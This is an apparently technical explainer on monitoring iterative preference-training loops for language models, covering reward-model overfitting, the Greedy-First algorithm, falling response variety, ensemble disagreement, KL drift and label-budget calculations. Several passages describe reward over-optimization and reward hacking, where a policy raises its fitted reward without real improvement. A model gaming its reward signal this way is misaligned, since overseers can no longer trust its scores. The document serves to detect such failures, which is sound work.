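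A reward model can be much less accurate on responses that its training data does not support. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the responses from a training run by whether they contained tokens that the reward model's training data did not support. They paired each response with one from the initial model and treated a stronger reward model's preference as correct. The trained reward model picked the better response 75.9% of the time when the data supported the responses and 58.1% when it did not. A loop that labels its own new responses repairs this gap only where it samples.

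Meta's production loop failed in a related way. The reward model preferred the twelfth version of the chat model to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, while successful versions typically scored 50% to 65%. In a week-long test with real users, use per active user fell by 2.9%. On a second set of prompts, taken from internal traffic, the new version's win rate under the reward model had been only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues blame an overfitted reward model, not a lack of exploration. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two sets, as a red flag. One failure is weak evidence for that exact threshold, but checking a second source of prompts takes little work.

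### Greedy-First

Bastani and colleagues used their theory of greedy choice to design *Greedy-First*, an algorithm that monitors itself. It works as follows for K options and prompts with d features.

1. Follow the greedy rule for t₀ rounds, where t₀ is much larger than Kd.
2. After each later round t, add up x xᵀ over the prompts on which the learner chose each option, and calculate the smallest eigenvalue of each option's sum.
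3. If any of these eigenvalues is below λ₀t/4, switch permanently to an algorithm that forces some trials of every option.

Here λ₀ is the constant from the covariate diversity condition. Under that condition, each option's smallest eigenvalue grows by at least λ₀/2 per round in expectation, and the threshold is set at half that rate to allow for chance. If λ₀ is unknown, Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating it by dividing the smallest eigenvalue after t₀ rounds by 2t₀, and switching immediately if the estimate is zero.

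Regret is of order log T for any number of options, even without covariate diversity, although the margin condition and the exploring algorithm's own assumptions must still hold. The original proof uses covariate diversity only to show that the eigenvalues grow. Greedy-First checks that growth directly, so the greedy bound applies until the check fails, and the exploring algorithm's bound applies afterwards. With two options and covariate diversity, the probability of an unnecessary switch is at most

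(2d/C) exp(−Ct₀), where C = λ₀/(40x_max²).

In the earlier example with four kinds of prompt, a starting period of about 1,500 rounds keeps this below 5%.

The simulations used 1,000 random problems in each of four settings. In the two settings with covariate diversity, Greedy-First never switched, so it matched greedy choice exactly. In the two settings with a constant term, it switched on 69 problems in one and 139 in the other, and had the lowest average regret of all the methods. Algorithms that always explore used trials for exploration even on the many problems where greedy choice would have worked.

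Greedy-First did best on the medical dataset where greedy choice got stuck. On the warfarin data, it detected that the high dose was being neglected and switched to deliberate exploration, which raised its regret over the available patients.

The test detects that an option is short of data, but the learner may be right to neglect that option. If an option is never the best choice, a good learner tries it less and less, so Greedy-First is certain to switch eventually. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker can then either explore the option or drop it.

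The test can also be slow. With an estimated λ₀, it triggers when an option's average growth falls below an eighth of its rate over the first t₀ rounds. If the learner abandons an option right after that period, the test triggers only at round 8t₀.

### A version for preference loops

A language model has no short list of options, but a lab can apply the same idea to the differences between responses. Before the run, it chooses the 10 or 20 directions in which pairs of reference responses differ most, using features from a frozen reward model. In each collection round, it averages

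p(1 − p) z zᵀ

over the new pairs, where z is again the difference in features and p is the predicted win probability. The smallest eigenvalue falls if pairs become nearly identical or one-sided.

The lab should calculate this separately for each collection round. With a running total, it would take until round 8 to notice a direction that the loop abandoned after round 1, and many runs have only three rounds. It is reasonable to look more closely when the value falls to an eighth of the first round's, but no theorem covers this per-round version. As with Greedy-First, an alarm may only mean that the loop has correctly stopped producing something bad, such as rude answers. The lab can find out by collecting a few dozen labels along the affected direction.

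### Falling variety among responses

Several experiments have measured how much preference training reduces variety. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) ran six rounds of DPO on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. Variety fell steadily across rounds, while accuracy on grade-school problems rose by 10 to 12 points. Variety fell further when they drew 50 samples per question instead of 10. The chance of at least one correct answer in 50 attempts hardly changed, which suggests that training mainly raised the probability of solutions the model could already produce.

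Training on fresh samples can remove more variety than training on a fixed set. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to invent people with a name, a city and a job. Among 10,000 outputs, the model trained on fixed pairs gave about 2,030 distinct values per attribute, and the one trained online gave about 850. Their quality scores were almost the same (0.142 and 0.139). All correctly formatted answers earned the same reward, so the exact regularized optimum would have kept the starting model's proportions among them. This was an extreme case, with a single prompt.

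The choice of measure matters because different measures of variety can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. On story writing, a word-level measure of variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model was using more varied wording for more similar stories. Token entropy can also mislead. In *REI* (2026), which trains models to generate ideas, token entropy converged in much the same way under all the methods, so it did not distinguish those that preserved variety.

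A fall in variety has several harmless or unrelated causes:

- **The objective.** A weak penalty concentrates the policy even when the rewards are right. In simulations with 4,924 sets of preferences, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) found that the final policy's entropy fell sharply as the inverse temperature, which acts like η, increased.
- **Fewer bad answers.** Karouzos and colleagues found that 83% of the decline on an instruction-following test remained when they counted only correct responses, but only 38% on a coding test.
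- **Earlier training.** Their reasoning model lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and only another 4% in DPO. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that fine-tuning strongly amplified preferences already present in the base model but did not create new ones.

A lab should therefore compare each round with the reference policy, not the base model, and measure differences in meaning only among good responses. It should also track the prompts for which the loop has found no good response. If all responses to a prompt look equally bad, a loss of variety among them is hard to explain as progress. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that in reinforcement learning, variety fell even on unsolved questions, and the trained model eventually solved fewer new training questions than the base model would have with the same number of samples.

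Monitoring can require little data. *B-STaR* (2024), a method for training models on their own solutions, uses only 600 questions to adjust the sampling temperature in every round.

### Pairs that no longer teach much

When the two responses in a pair are almost the same, the label gives little information about what people prefer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using a loop where the model judges its own responses. Over successive rounds, the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses, as scored by a separate judge, shrank ninefold. They also prove that the DPO gradient vanishes as the model's internal representations of the two responses converge. To counter this, they take rejected responses from the initial model when those score lower, and look for better preferred responses with a temporary model trained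 one step ahead. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.7% to 29.4%.

Nearly identical pairs can also mean that the loop has succeeded, since both responses to an easy prompt may be as good as they need to be. To tell success from a stall, the lab can compare the current policy's responses with another model's on the same prompts. If the other model often wins, the loop has converged too early.

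The opposite symptom is that one kind of response always wins, such as the longer one or the one from the newer checkpoint. These labels mostly confirm what the reward model already predicts. But a lab that pairs the best response with the worst creates lopsided pairs on purpose, so it should measure how often one side wins on randomly chosen pairs. Annotator bias is another possible cause. Nie and colleagues compare how often features such as emojis and stock phrases occur in preferred and rejected responses, and they ask annotators to flag phrases that recur across conversations.

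### Disagreement on responses from outside the loop

Like the members of an epistemic neural network, separate reward models trained on the same comparisons can disagree about unfamiliar responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures this disagreement as the standard deviation of a response's score across models trained on different random seeds or parts of the data. For preferences, a better measure is the standard deviation of the difference between two responses' scores. If three models score a pair as (2, 1), (5, 4) and (9, 8), the raw scores vary widely, but all three models give the first response a 73% chance of winning.

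To use this as a warning sign, a lab needs a fixed panel of prompts with responses from other models. It tracks how much the reward models disagree on the panel and on the loop's own pairs. If disagreement falls on both, the reward models are learning something general from the labels. If it falls only on the loop's pairs, the reward models still can't reliably score the other models' responses. Ambiguous prompts and very strange responses can also keep disagreement high, so the panel should contain responses that people might prefer.

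Low disagreement is weaker evidence than high disagreement because, as Dai and colleagues warn, all the models in an ensemble may make the same errors on unfamiliar responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which labeling the examples on which an ensemble disagreed worked no better than labeling randomly chosen ones. Only labels on outside responses can rule out a shared error.

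### Growing distance from the reference

The KL divergence from the original reference shows how far the policy has moved from the responses that the earliest labels describe. Some growth is normal, but there is a limit. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the regularized optimum must earn enough extra reward to cover its own:

β × KL divergence ≤ gain in average fitted reward over the reference.

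If β is 0.1 and the average reward has risen by 1.5, a divergence above 15 would mean that the policy scores worse than the starting model on the loop's objective. The optimizer may have failed, or the lab may have reset the reference during the run. In a run with resets, the lab needs to measure the divergence from the original checkpoint. Longer responses can also raise the total divergence, since it adds up over tokens.

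A run can be unhealthy even when its KL divergence is steady. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes runs that collapse onto a few kinds of response while the reward improves, the KL divergence stabilizes and every individual output scores well.

The win rate can also rise at first and decline later. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the win rate of ordinary iterative DPO peaked at 28.7% in round 2 and fell to 23.4% in round 3. When the reference was an average of earlier models, the win rate reached 31.6% in round 3. This fits the idea that drift caused the decline, although averaging the models may have helped in other ways.

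### Audit the loop with outside responses

Warning signs are a reason to look more closely, but only new labels can show whether the loop is missing better responses. A small audit in each round can provide these labels.

1. Reserve about 5% of the labels, or 1,000 of 20,000, and draw their prompts at random from the ordinary pool.
2. For each prompt, generate one response from the current policy as usual.
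3. Get a second response from outside the normal loop. Use other models for a third of the prompts, a higher temperature for another third, and an exploring rule for the rest, such as choosing the candidate on which the reward models disagree most.
4. Record the reward model's predicted win probability before the annotators see the pair.
5. Compare predicted and actual win rates for each source.

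Outside responses can have a high win rate even when the reward model is accurate. If a stronger model's responses win 70% of the time and the reward model predicted 70%, the reward model already scores good responses accurately, but the policy is failing to produce them. The lab then needs a better reference model or a weaker penalty. If the reward model predicted 20% and the outside responses won 30%, the reward model is undervaluing responses that the loop rarely samples. With 333 labels on outside responses, this 10-point gap is more than four standard errors.

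Meta's loop already includes outside responses, which Nie and colleagues describe drawing from a pool of models or from prompts that rewrite a response. A lab with a similar design could therefore run this check on the labels it normally collects.

If the audit finds a gap, the lab can test whether exploration improves the policy. It starts two branches from the same checkpoint and gives each the same number of labels. One continues greedy collection, and the other uses perhaps a quarter of its labels on outside responses, because 5% may be too few to change the policy noticeably. After at least two rounds, fresh annotators compare the models on new prompts. The lab should not use the loop's own reward model for this comparison, since it is trying to find that model's errors.

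### How many comparisons the audit needs

Suppose each branch's model plays against the same baseline and wins about half the time. To detect a difference of δ between their win rates with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each branch needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / δ² ≈ 3.92/δ²

comparisons. A difference of 2 points takes about 9,800 per branch. Comparing the two models directly is cheaper. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one model ties with the baseline and the other beats it 52% of the time, the second also beats the first 52% of the time. The lab then has only one win rate to estimate, and it knows that the value for equal models is exactly 50%.

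| Difference in win rate | Against a baseline, per branch | Against a baseline, total | Direct comparison, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 78,500 | 19,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 | 4,900 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 8,720 | 2,180 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 | 780 |
| 10 points | 390 | 780 | 195 |

Doubling the difference cuts the number of comparisons needed by three quarters. These figures assume one comparison per prompt, because several comparisons on the same prompt are not independent.

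Small gains are rarely worth measuring with human labels. The best bonus in the DEPO experiments gained 1.6 points on held-out prompts, which was worth roughly 5,400 labels, but detecting a gain of that size takes about 7,700 direct comparisons. A lab can use an AI judge to look for small differences and save its annotators for large ones. About 780 human comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss from greedy collection.

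Having annotators compare more responses doesn't remove the variation between training runs. If repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) accounts for this by training each method three times, and reports gains for its exploring method that are much larger than the spread between runs.

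A random sample of prompts also includes too few of each rare type to detect a failure on that type. If a type makes up 2% of the pool, 780 random comparisons include only about 16 prompts of that type. The lab should sample important rare types separately and decide in advance how large a loss on each would matter.

### What to change when the audit finds a problem

Greedy-First switches the whole algorithm, but a preference loop can explore on only some prompts. If the reward model undervalues outside responses to coding questions, the lab can include those responses in a fixed share of coding pairs and leave the rest of the loop unchanged. This resembles the forced trials in Greedy-First and needs no uncertainty bonus. Once predicted and actual win rates agree again, the lab can reduce the share but keep the small audit in case the problem returns.

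If variety has fallen but the audit finds no undervalued responses, the lab can change how it selects training data before it pays for more labels. Qin and colleagues kept responses from all earlier rounds, removed outliers, and chose a varied set for training. With 50 samples per question, this raised the variety of correct answers on their word-level measure from 0.309 to 0.448, while accuracy stayed about the same (72.2% compared with 71.8%). A program could check the answers to their problems, so reusing old responses required no new labels. In a loop with human annotators, the lab can also reuse old comparisons, but any new pairing of old responses needs a new label.
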